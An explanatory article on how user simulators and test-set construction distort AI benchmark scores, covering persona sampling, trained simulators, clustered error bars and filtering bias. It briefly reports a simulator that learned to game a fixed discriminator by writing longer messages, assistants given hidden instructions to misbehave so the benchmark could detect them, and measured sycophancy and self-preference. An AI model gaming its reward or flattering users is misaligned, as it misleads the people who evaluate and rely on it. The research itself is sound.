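Triaridis and colleagues also used a language model to find the behaviours. GPT-5-mini compared 600 real conversations in small batches and listed what the users in each batch had in common and how they differed. It then merged duplicate attributes and recorded which ones applied to each conversation. One version of the list had 84 attributes and another had 465. For each new user, a program draws a combination of attributes that the simulator has to follow.

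The program doesn't draw the attributes independently. In one of the sampling methods, it goes through the list in random order and chooses each attribute according to how often real users combined it with those already chosen. If people who write in fragments rarely describe their whole kitchen, few simulated users will do both. When too few real users share the combination so far, the program ignores the least informative of those choices, so it can create combinations that never occurred in the 600 conversations.

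These are the JS divergences from real users on coding:

| Simulator | Goal only | PersonaHub persona | 84 attributes | 465 attributes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 0.587 | 0.616 | 0.532 | 0.537 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.517 | 0.537 | 0.309 | 0.316 |
| GPT-4o | 0.636 | 0.653 | 0.366 | 0.373 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 0.607 | 0.617 | 0.328 | 0.313 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 0.609 | 0.606 | 0.298 | 0.315 |

Four of the five models got much closer to real users, and the short list worked about as well as the long one. With Kimi K2.6, the share of real behaviour groups that contained a simulated user rose from 39% to 78%. GPT-5-mini improved least, even though it had written the attributes for all five models, so a model can apparently recognise a behaviour without being able to act it out. These numbers aren't comparable with those for the 24 simulators, because the assistant here was GPT-5.4.

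Part of the improvement may come from instructing the simulators in roughly the same terms the test uses. The attributes are a language model's descriptions of behaviour, and the measure compares descriptions of the same kind. The improvement is still large enough to be useful, and the 600 conversations were separate from those in the test.

Pasting real examples into the prompt and asking for more of the same added little variety when Triaridis and colleagues tried it with weather reports, for which they knew the true mix of conditions. With all the source reports in the prompt, the model reproduced 24% of the real combinations of conditions, compared with 21% without them. As with topics, the random choice needs to be made outside the model. When a program drew the conditions first, the share rose to 68%.

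The method requires real conversations from the kind of user it is meant to simulate. Simulated users built with attributes from WildChat coding sessions will resemble people who use WildChat for coding, who may have little in common with hospital patients or cooks.

### Models trained to write the user's side

Chat models learn to write an assistant's messages, which may be why they are so helpful when simulating users. Trained simulators instead learn to write the user's messages from real chats. One of these, UserLM-8b, came closest to real users in communication style on both coding and writing, despite having only 8 billion parameters.

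The weakness of these models is that they lose track of their task. Gul, Laban and colleagues (2026), in *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural*, show UserLM-8b ending a conversation before stating all its requirements. In a benchmark, this is worse than sounding artificial. If the simulated user never mentions its nut allergy, an assistant that suggests almond cake is marked wrong even though it made no mistake.

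Gul and colleagues tried to fix this with further training that rewards a simulator both for conveying its goal and for sounding real. To reward realism, they trained a small model, called a discriminator, to tell real users' messages from simulated ones, and rewarded the simulator when the discriminator mistook its messages for real ones. Within 75 training steps, the simulator learned to exploit a fixed discriminator by writing fewer but much longer messages. Retraining the discriminator every 25 steps stopped such exploits from working.

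UserLM-2.0 was tested on 2,000 goals. A conversation counted as valid if it conveyed at least 80% of the goal, ended properly, avoided basic faults such as copying out the instructions, and had user messages that at least one of three detectors classified as human-written. 46.2% of UserLM-2.0's conversations were valid, compared with 14.1% for the best earlier simulator. GPT-5.6 Sol was the most natural of the ordinary chat models told to play a user, but only 10.2% of its conversations were classified as human-written by any of the detectors.

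More than half of UserLM-2.0's conversations are therefore unusable by this standard, and passing one detector out of three is a lenient requirement. A builder could generate about twice as many conversations as needed and discard the unusable ones, but should check which ones remain. Goals with many parts are harder to convey in full, so filtering could leave mostly users who want something simple. The test is also applied to each conversation separately, so it doesn't measure whether the valid ones are as varied as real ones.

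### Base models and tandems

A base model is a language model before its developers train it to follow instructions. It has learned to continue all kinds of human writing, including rude and rambling messages, and doesn't yet write like an assistant. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* compares seven base models with later versions of the same models by having each write a user's next message in a real conversation. On a scale where 1 means that generated and human messages are indistinguishable as groups, the larger base models scored between 0.95 and 0.97, and the later versions scored much lower.

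In one travel-planning test, instruction-tuned models playing the user expressed an average of 2.8 to 6.6 preferences per message, depending on the model, while people expressed 0.9 and base models 0.9 to 1.2. In one example, the user had ten preferences, including outdoor seating, and the assistant opened by asking how they were. The real person and the base model both replied that they were fine. The instruction-tuned model replied that it was good, then asked for places to visit and brought up COVID precautions and outdoor seating.

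These results probably overstate how well a base model would work in a benchmark. The model was continuing a real conversation and could imitate the person's earlier messages, whereas a simulator usually starts with only a goal. The scores near 1 also come from embedding the raw text of the messages, which can miss differences in behaviour. When Mehri and colleagues gave a small base model only a goal and had it hold whole writing conversations, its JS divergence was 0.557, compared with 0.609 for the instruction-tuned version. That is a small improvement, given that the divergence between real users was only 0.020. They tested only one pair of models, so a larger base model might do better.

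Base models also wander off topic and lose track of their goals in long conversations. A tandem is meant to prevent this by having a base model write several candidate messages and an instruction-tuned model choose one. The second model isn't allowed to edit the message, since it would probably tidy it up. In restaurant and travel bookings, a tandem matched the order in which people make requests, give details and confirm them more closely than any single model did. For sequences of three such moves, its divergence from the human order was 0.280, compared with 0.325 to 0.331 for the larger base models and 0.321 to 0.389 for their later versions.

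### Mixing simulators

Two unrealistic simulators can together produce a realistic mix of users if their errors cancel out. In the earlier example, 80% of simulated users explained everything at once, 15% revealed details gradually and 5% gave curt orders. A second simulator with shares of 20%, 45% and 35% would be just as unrealistic. But a builder who took half of the conversations from each would get 50%, 30% and 20%, which are exactly the real shares.

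Most simulators err in the same direction. When Mehri and colleagues compared the 24 simulators with one another, 30% of the pairs had a JS divergence below 0.10, so the simulators in those pairs were much closer to each other than to real users. Mixing simulators therefore reduced the divergence from real users only a little. On coding, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 together had a divergence of 0.226, compared with 0.246 for Gemini alone. On writing, combining Gemini with the very different UserLM-8b gave 0.401, compared with 0.411 for UserLM-8b alone. Mixing can also increase the divergence, as when adding Claude Haiku 4.5 to Gemma 4 31B raised it from 0.297 to 0.346 on coding.

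A set of simulated conversations can match the mix of behaviours in real ones even if no single conversation is convincing. In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026) therefore scored simulators separately on how well they matched real users as a group and how well they preserved each user's goal, requirements and manner. They used 351 real sessions in which people built things such as apps, games and design assets with an AI agent. MIMESIS-9B, a simulator trained to imitate users, scored 82 out of 100 on the group measure, level with a standard prompted simulator and behind only one other. It scored 61 on the individual measure, the lowest of the six. Zhou and colleagues themselves built the simulators that did best on both measures, using a detailed profile of each real user, and language models did much of the judging, so the exact ranking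 deserves some caution.

The individual failures are easy to recognise. One real user complained that the colour of an on-screen marker wasn't updating. The simulated version, played by GPT-5.6 Terra, told the agent which function calls to fix. Another real user chose alternate history as the subject of a video channel, while the simulated one chose internet mysteries and then approved a logo for the channel. The group statistics would not reveal the second failure, because real users also choose subjects and approve logos.

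Group statistics can improve even when conversations get worse. Zhou and colleagues cut some simulated conversations short, before the user could inspect the work and ask for corrections. The simulator normally talked for longer than real users, so the cuts brought the conversations closer to the real length and raised the group scores. A builder choosing between the two versions by those scores would have kept the truncated one.

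## How does a narrow or skewed set distort benchmark scores?

At a diversity setting of 0.2, *Bloom* builds a set of 50 conversations from ten scenarios, each in five versions that differ in small details. An assistant that gives a kidney patient bad advice in one version will often do the same when the patient has a different name or job, so the other versions add little information. If an assistant passes 35 of the 50 conversations, its 70% score is less certain than the same score from 50 unrelated conversations.

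### Effective sample size

The effective sample size is the number of unrelated conversations that would give an equally precise average. To derive it, let n be the number of conversations, m the number of versions of each scenario, σ² the variance of a single score, and ρ the correlation between the scores of two versions of the same scenario. When you add up all n scores, each conversation contributes σ² to the variance of the total, plus ρσ² for each of the m − 1 other versions of its scenario:

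Var(total) = nσ² + n(m − 1)ρσ²

The average is the total divided by n, so its variance is this amount divided by n²:

Var(average) = (σ²/n) × (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

With unrelated conversations, the variance would be just σ²/n. The effective sample size is therefore:

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Ten scenarios in five versions each give 50 test conversations. Assuming a correlation of 0.5 between scores on versions of the same scenario, the effective sample size is 50 / (1 + 4 × 0.5) ≈ 17. Survey researchers call the divisor the design effect. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, credits it to Kish.

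The standard error is multiplied by the square root of the design effect. Treating the 50 conversations as unrelated gives a standard error of 6.5 percentage points and a 95% interval from 57% to 83%. With a design effect of 3, the standard error is 11.2 points and the interval runs from 48% to 92%. A builder who used the first interval might claim that the assistant passes more than half the time, which the second interval doesn't support.

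Writing more versions hardly helps, but writing more scenarios does:

| Scenarios | Versions of each | Conversations | Effective sample size (ρ = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 50 | 17 |
| 10 | 20 | 200 | 19 |
| 25 | 2 | 50 | 33 |
| 50 | 1 | 50 | 50 |

At this correlation, ten scenarios can never be worth more than 20 unrelated conversations, however many versions the builder generates.

The correlation would be 0.5 if an assistant passed half of the scenarios about 85% of the time and the other half about 15% of the time. In *FIGS*, Pulipaka and colleagues ran 100 sycophancy scenarios three times with each of three assistants, and between 49% and 62% of the scenarios, depending on the assistant, got the same verdict all three times. Given the assistants' overall failure rates, this implies a correlation of roughly 0.25 to 0.5 between runs of the same scenario, which suggests that 0.5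 is towards the high end. The 50 conversations would then be worth between 17 and 25 independent ones. Versions with altered details may be somewhat less alike than exact reruns, and so worth a little more.

### Clustered standard errors

A builder with the results in hand doesn't have to guess the correlation. Miller, in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), recommends clustered standard errors, which social scientists use for data that come in groups. If SE is the ordinary standard error, sᵢ the score of one conversation and s̄ the average score, then:

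SE(clustered)² = SE² + (1/n²) Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄)

The sum runs over all pairs of different conversations from the same scenario, counting each pair in both orders. Two conversations that both pass or both fail usually increase the sum, and two with opposite results decrease it.

Suppose each of the ten scenarios has five versions, and the assistant passes 5, 5, 5, 5, 4, 4, 3, 2, 1 and 1 of them, for a total of 35 out of 50. The clustered standard error is 9.9 points, compared with 6.5 if all 50 conversations are treated as unrelated. If the assistant had passed every version of seven scenarios and none of the other three, the clustered error would be about 14.5 points, the same as for ten unrelated conversations. Miller describes the method as a "sliding scale" between complete correlation and none.

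With only ten scenarios, even this error bar is likely to be too small. *GYROval* cites about 50 clusters as the usual minimum. With 11 to 20 clusters, it puts the false-alarm rate at 8% to 12% for tests meant to have a 5% rate. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) advises against the usual error bars for benchmarks with fewer than a few hundred items. For clustered questions, it proposes a Bayesian model in which each cluster has its own pass rate, which varies around the overall rate.

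Another option is a mixed-effects model, which adds the same random shift to every score in a cluster. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) points out that this assumes the same correlation within every cluster. But one benchmark scenario might have five nearly identical versions, while another has five quite different ones. Miller's formula uses the data to account for such differences.

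All these methods require the builder to know which conversations belong together. *Bloom* records its variants, but diversity collapse can produce others that aren't recorded. If a generator writes 50 scenarios separately and 25 of them involve a nut allergy, a program that treats each scenario as its own cluster won't adjust for the repetition. Grouping the finished conversations by topic before calculating the error would catch at least the obvious repetition.

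Error bars don't account for situations missing from the test set. Suppose a builder wants to cover ten diets equally but generates 1,000 independent conversations that are all about nut allergies, and the assistant passes 90% of them. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 88% to 92%. If the assistant passes only 60% of conversations about the other nine diets, its pass rate over the intended range is 63%. Generating another 9,000 conversations about nut allergies would narrow the interval but leave it centered near 90%.

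### How much a skewed mix matters

A skewed mix of situations changes a benchmark's average only if the assistant does better in some situations than in others.

*FIGS* has nearly equal numbers of scenarios in each domain, so its results show how failure rates differ between domains. Averaged over eight assistants, the sycophancy failure rate was 57% for family and friends, 56% for both intimate relationships and work, 40% for health, finance and law, and 30% for science and technology. A set with three quarters of its conversations about science and one quarter about family would have a failure rate of about 37%. Reversing the shares would raise it to 50% with the same assistants. A generator that tends to produce technical topics without guidance could easily produce the first mix. Pulipaka and colleagues suggest that technical questions give an assistant facts to rely on, while family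 disputes depend on feelings and loyalties.

The mix of severity levels would have mattered much less. Failure rates were 46.5% at low severity, 46.7% at medium and 48.6% at high, so a set with only low-severity scenarios would have given nearly the same result, though the builders could not have known this before running the benchmark.

Conversation length made a large difference. For each failed conversation, the judge quoted the sentence that showed the failure most clearly. For sycophancy, only 6% of these quotes came from the assistant's first reply, and nearly a third came from the fifth. The clearest failure isn't always the earliest, so some assistants may have become sycophantic sooner. Still, a benchmark of single questions would probably miss most of this sycophancy, even if it covered every domain.

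### Keeping the conversations that models fail

Some benchmark builders deliberately skew their sets towards conversations that existing models handle badly. Sirdeshmukh and colleagues accepted a conversation for *MultiChallenge* only if at least three of six models failed it. For *EvolMem*, Shen and colleagues tested DeepSeek-V3.2 on each dialogue they had generated from a topic, and removed those on which it scored 0.8 or more out of 1. *FIGS* has two candidates for each place in the benchmark and prefers the one that DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash fails.

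The argument for doing this is that conversations every assistant passes can't show which assistants are better. When Sirdeshmukh and colleagues designed *MultiChallenge*, leading models already had near-perfect scores on older multi-turn benchmarks such as MT-Bench.

Suppose two assistants pass all the easy conversations, which make up 90% of the total, but one passes 80% of the hard ones and the other 60%. On a random sample of 100 conversations, their expected scores are 98% and 96%, and the 2-point difference has a standard error of about 2.4 points. On 100 hard conversations, the expected difference is 20 points, with a standard error of about 6.3. The better assistant would nearly always score higher on the hard set, but often wouldn't on the random sample. This is a strong reason to filter out easy conversations when editing each conversation takes over an hour, as it did for *MultiChallenge*.

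One drawback of filtering is that it changes the mix of situations. If a set has 90 conversations about allergies and 10 about kidney disease, and the selecting model fails 9 of the allergy conversations and 6 of the kidney disease ones, keeping only the failures raises the share of kidney disease from 10% to 40%. Choosing between candidates for the same place in the set, as *FIGS* does, at least keeps the planned number of conversations in each cell.

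Filtering can also be unfair to the models used to select scenarios. Suppose assistant A fails 40% of all candidates, and the builder generates two candidates for each place in the benchmark and keeps one that A fails if there is one. A will have failed the chosen candidate in 1 − 0.6² = 64% of places. Some of those failures were bad luck, so they won't all recur when A is run again. If the correlation between runs of the same scenario is 0.5, A will fail 40 + 0.5 × (64 − 40) = 52% of the finished benchmark. Assistant B also fails 40% of all candidates, but the correlation between its failures and A's is only 0.2. B will fail 40 + 0.2 × (64 − 40) ≈ 45% of the benchmark, so it looks 7 points better than A although the two are equally good.

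*MultiChallenge* shows signs of this bias. The filter alone capped the average pass rate of the six models used for selection at 50%, so the finding that all six scored below 50% is partly a product of the design. In a later test with automatic grading, Llama 3.2 3B scored 16.9%, higher than two of the six, GPT-4o (12.9%) and Llama 3.1 405B (16.5%), even though the latter is over 100 times larger. The small model's score came mainly from version editing, which has only 41 conversations, so chance may also have contributed.

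Sirdeshmukh and colleagues acknowledge the bias but point out that the best two of the six models still beat every open model they tested later. This point is convincing because the bias worked against those two models. The researchers also argue that comparisons between those open models and future models from the same six families will be fair. That is less certain, since a new model may share its predecessor's weaknesses.

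The direction of the bias also helps in interpreting the *EvolMem* results. Shen and colleagues tested four memory systems built on DeepSeek-V3.2, and the best scored 48.7%, compared with 52.2% for DeepSeek-V3.2 alone. The filter had removed dialogues that DeepSeek-V3.2 handled well alone, so it probably didn't create this advantage. DeepSeek's rank among the language models is much less certain. It came fifth of seven, but the second-place model scored only 52.8%. If the filter lowered DeepSeek's score by even one point more than it lowered the others', DeepSeek would have come second without it.

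A builder can remove the most direct disadvantage by filtering with models that won't appear in the ranking. The set still isn't neutral, because a ranked model related to one of the filtering models may fail the same conversations.

Automatic grading also limits which conversations a test set includes. When a judge model read whole *MultiChallenge* conversations and the general criteria, it agreed with people only 37% of the time. Giving it a specific yes-or-no question for each conversation raised this to 94%. Sirdeshmukh and colleagues therefore left out conversations for which current models couldn't answer the specific question, and kept them private for later use. The published set may have too few of the failures that are hardest to recognise.

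### Changing the model that writes the scenarios

Even without a filter, the choice of generator can skew a set. Gupta and colleagues generated sets of 100 political questions with different models and settings, three times each, and classified the questions from conservative to neutral to Democratic. The questions differed between models in both slant and type.

Almost all of GPT-5's questions were neutral. Grok 4 wrote many more questions with a Democratic slant than any other generator, and Kimi K2 wrote more with a conservative slant. Adding two example questions, one from each side, made the results more partisan in both directions. Giving the generator web search and links to both parties' platforms made the questions mostly neutral and about policy. The effect of reasoning is unclear because the main text reports that the generator's reasoning effort made no meaningful difference,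 while the appendix reports that switching reasoning off produced an almost perfect political balance.

The topics hardly changed in any of these experiments, so counting topics would not have revealed the shift in slant. Gupta and colleagues didn't run chatbots on the different sets, so the experiment doesn't show how much the measured bias would have changed. An assistant that agrees too readily with partisan users could look balanced on GPT-5's questions, because few of those questions invite it to take a side.

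A separate experiment did measure the effect on scores for self-preference, in which a model that should judge neutrally picks its own work. When the generator was given an example that labelled one option as the assistant's own, it wrote similar tests, and the measured rate of self-preference rose. Without an example, it tended to write subtler tests, such as a request to rank three anonymous research abstracts, one of which described a training method like Claude's. Both kinds of test are reasonable, but a reader can't tell from a single percentage which kind produced it.

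### Changing the model that plays the user

Gupta and colleagues also kept the scenarios fixed and changed the model that played the user. They gave some assistants hidden instructions to behave oddly, for example to become more and more enthusiastic as a conversation went on. *Bloom* should score such an assistant much higher for that behaviour than the same model without the instructions. For growing enthusiasm, the difference was about 6 points on a 10-point scale with three of the four user models, but only about 1 point with GPT-5.

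This evidence is unusually clear because the researchers knew which assistants had the problem. A benchmark with GPT-5 as the user could have made an assistant with a deliberately planted fault look nearly normal. Gupta and colleagues found GPT-5 especially good at simulating complex technical environments, so this result doesn't mean it is a poor simulator in general.

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct comparison of simulated users with people. It uses τ-bench, in which an AI agent handles requests from airline and retail customers and succeeds if the company's database ends up in the expected state. In the study, 451 paid participants role-played the customers in 165 tasks, with three conversations per task, and 31 language models then played the same customers. The agent was always GPT-5.2.

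The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people, but in up to 77.8% with simulated users. Its success rate was higher with most of the 27 general-purpose models that simulated users than with people. Chance is unlikely to explain the 14-point gap, because the standard error of the human result would be only about 3 points even if the three conversations about each task had a correlation of 0.5. The typical gap is smaller, though, because 77.8% is the highest of many simulator results.

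Customers simulated by GPT-4o made the agent's work easier than human participants did. GPT-4o used three words or fewer in 1% of its messages, compared with 29% for people. In one task, the customer wanted to return an air purifier but didn't know the order number. GPT-4o explained this in full sentences and finished in three turns. The human participant typed "Daiki Johnson 80273", got an error, tried another identifier and needed eight turns. In another task, the agent looked up the wrong flight. The participant repeated "Wrong reservation", while GPT-4o apologised and agreed to add bags to the wrong trip.

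Role-play may have made the human result worse than it would be with real customers. Someone who has booked a flight to Chicago probably knows more about the trip than a participant who has just read about it. The success measure is also crude, because participants rated as successful 70.6% of the conversations that τ-bench marked as failures. The comparison between people and simulators is still informative because both had the same tasks, agent and scoring, but 63.6% isn't a good estimate of how many real customers would be satisfied.

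A lower success rate doesn't prove that a simulator is more realistic. All four models trained specifically to imitate people produced lower success rates than human users did. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the models' difficulty following complex instructions. For instance, UserLM-8b sometimes introduced itself as the customer service agent.

A simulator can also produce about the right success rate while behaving very unrealistically. Zhou and colleagues sorted the tasks into five levels of difficulty and averaged the gap in success rates between simulated and human users. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a gap of 8 points, the same as between different groups of people. But its communication style scored 26 out of 100 for similarity to people, while people scored 87 when compared with one another. DeepSeek-V3.1, the most realistic simulator overall, had a larger gap of 12 points.

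In a small test on 50 tasks, trying to correct the behaviour with a prompt widened the gap in success rates from 18 points to 29. The researchers told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, push back and show frustration. It became less polite and gave away less at the start, which brought it closer to people, but it also expressed uncertainty twice as often as they did.

In *FIGS*, Pulipaka and colleagues tested three assistants with three user simulators, from the weakest (DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the benchmark's usual simulator) to the strongest (GPT-6 Astra). Each failure rate is based on 100 scenarios. The validation scenarios test whether the assistant acknowledges the user's feelings and choices, and in these the assistants had instructions to put accuracy first.

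| Assistant | Failure | DeepSeek as user | Gemma as user | GPT-6 Astra as user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Sycophancy | 42% | 38% | 42% |
| GLM 5.3 | Sycophancy | 57% | 62% | 64% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Sycophancy | 67% | 70% | 72% |
| GLM 5.3 | Validation | 10% | 12% | 31% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Validation | 17% | 25% | 42% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Validation | 40% | 54% | 63% |

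The choice of simulator had little effect on sycophancy scores but a large effect on validation scores. An audit of 28 scenarios that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash passed with the weakest simulator and failed with the strongest suggests why. GPT-6 Astra, the strongest simulator, brought up the user's hurt feelings again in later messages, so an assistant that kept ignoring them failed more clearly. It also pressed for unqualified judgements about other people. The weakest simulator asked cleaner, more analytical questions, which an assistant focused on accuracy could answer well.

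Here the more capable simulator made the test harder, whereas most general-purpose simulators made τ-bench easier than people did, so a builder can't assume that simulated users always inflate scores. Nobody ran the *FIGS* scenarios with people, so it isn't known which of the three simulators gives the most accurate rate.

### When rankings survive

If a skewed set lowers every assistant's score by about the same amount, their ranking stays the same. In the *FIGS* test, validation failures were 21 to 25 points higher with the strongest simulator than with the weakest for all three assistants, but their rankings on validation and sycophancy didn't change. The relative difference between two assistants can still change, however. Gemini 3.8 Flash failed at validation four times as often as GLM 5.3 with the weakest simulator, but only twice as often with the strongest.

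Three assistants with large gaps between them are easy to rank. Gupta and colleagues compared rankings of four Claude models by self-preference, using Kendall's W, which is 1 if all the rankings are identical and averages 1 divided by the number of rankings if they are unrelated.

| What changed | Settings compared | Kendall's W | Average if unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of example transcripts | 5 | 0.66 | 0.20 |
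| Maximum conversation length | 4 | 0.63 | 0.25 |
| Reasoning effort of the models running the test | 4 | 0.38 | 0.25 |

The rankings were fairly stable under the first two changes. When reasoning effort changed, the rankings agreed so little that the agreement could easily be chance. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed the least self-preference in nearly every setting, and most of the movement was among the other three models. A clear winner can therefore be reliable even when the rest of the ranking isn't.

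In *EvolMem*, four of the seven models had overall scores between 52.2% and 52.8%, so a change of generator could easily reorder them.

Testing every assistant on the same conversations makes comparisons between them more precise. An unusually hard scenario lowers all the scores, so much of its effect cancels out in the difference. Suppose two assistants each have a standard error of 11.2 points, as in the example with ten scenarios. If they took separate tests, the difference between their scores would have a standard error of about 16 points. If they took the same test and the chance errors in their scores had a correlation of 0.8, it would be about 7 points. Less of the error cancels out with live user simulators, because the conversations diverge. When Pulipaka and colleagues reran scenarios with the same assistant and simulator, only 2% of the pairs were essentially the same conversation.

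For a skewed mix of situations, there is a simple rule. The difference between the scores of assistants A and B is:

Σ wᵢ(aᵢ − bᵢ)

Here wᵢ is the share of situation i, and aᵢ and bᵢ are the pass rates of A and B in that situation. Some mix of situations will put B ahead if, and only if, B does better than A in at least one of them. A builder can check this by comparing the assistants within each domain or cell, as long as each has enough conversations.

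A benchmark can't test situations it leaves out, and omitting a single skill can change which model ranks first. Gemini 3 Pro came first in *EvolMem* with 67.5%, well ahead of GPT-5.1. Much of this lead came from habituation, which means keeping up a habit the user has established. Gemini scored 84% on it, and no other model scored above 26%. Averaging only the other six skills would put Gemini fourth and GPT-5.1 first. In *FIGS*, Grok 4.6 had the lowest sycophancy failure rate of the eight assistants under the standard prompt, at 26.2%. It also had the highest failure rate for validation, at 26.4%, while none of the others exceeded 5.5%. A benchmark that measured only sycophancy would have ranked it first without showing how often it was cold to users.

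These studies mostly haven't tested whether agents rank the same with simulated users as with real ones. Zhou and colleagues ranked five simulators by realism and found that the order stayed much the same when they replaced GPT-5.2 with another agent. But people talked only to GPT-5.2, so the study can't show whether they would rank several agents as the simulators do. The researchers recommend using simulators for broad comparisons of agents, then having people repeat a smaller set of tasks that includes easy and hard ones from every domain.

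That check costs more when the agents' success rates are closer. To confirm a difference between 70% and 60%, a builder would need about 180 unrelated conversations with each agent for the gap to be twice its standard error. At the roughly $11 per conversation that Dou and colleagues paid, those 360 conversations would cost about $4,000. Confirming a 2-point difference would take about 25 times as many conversations.
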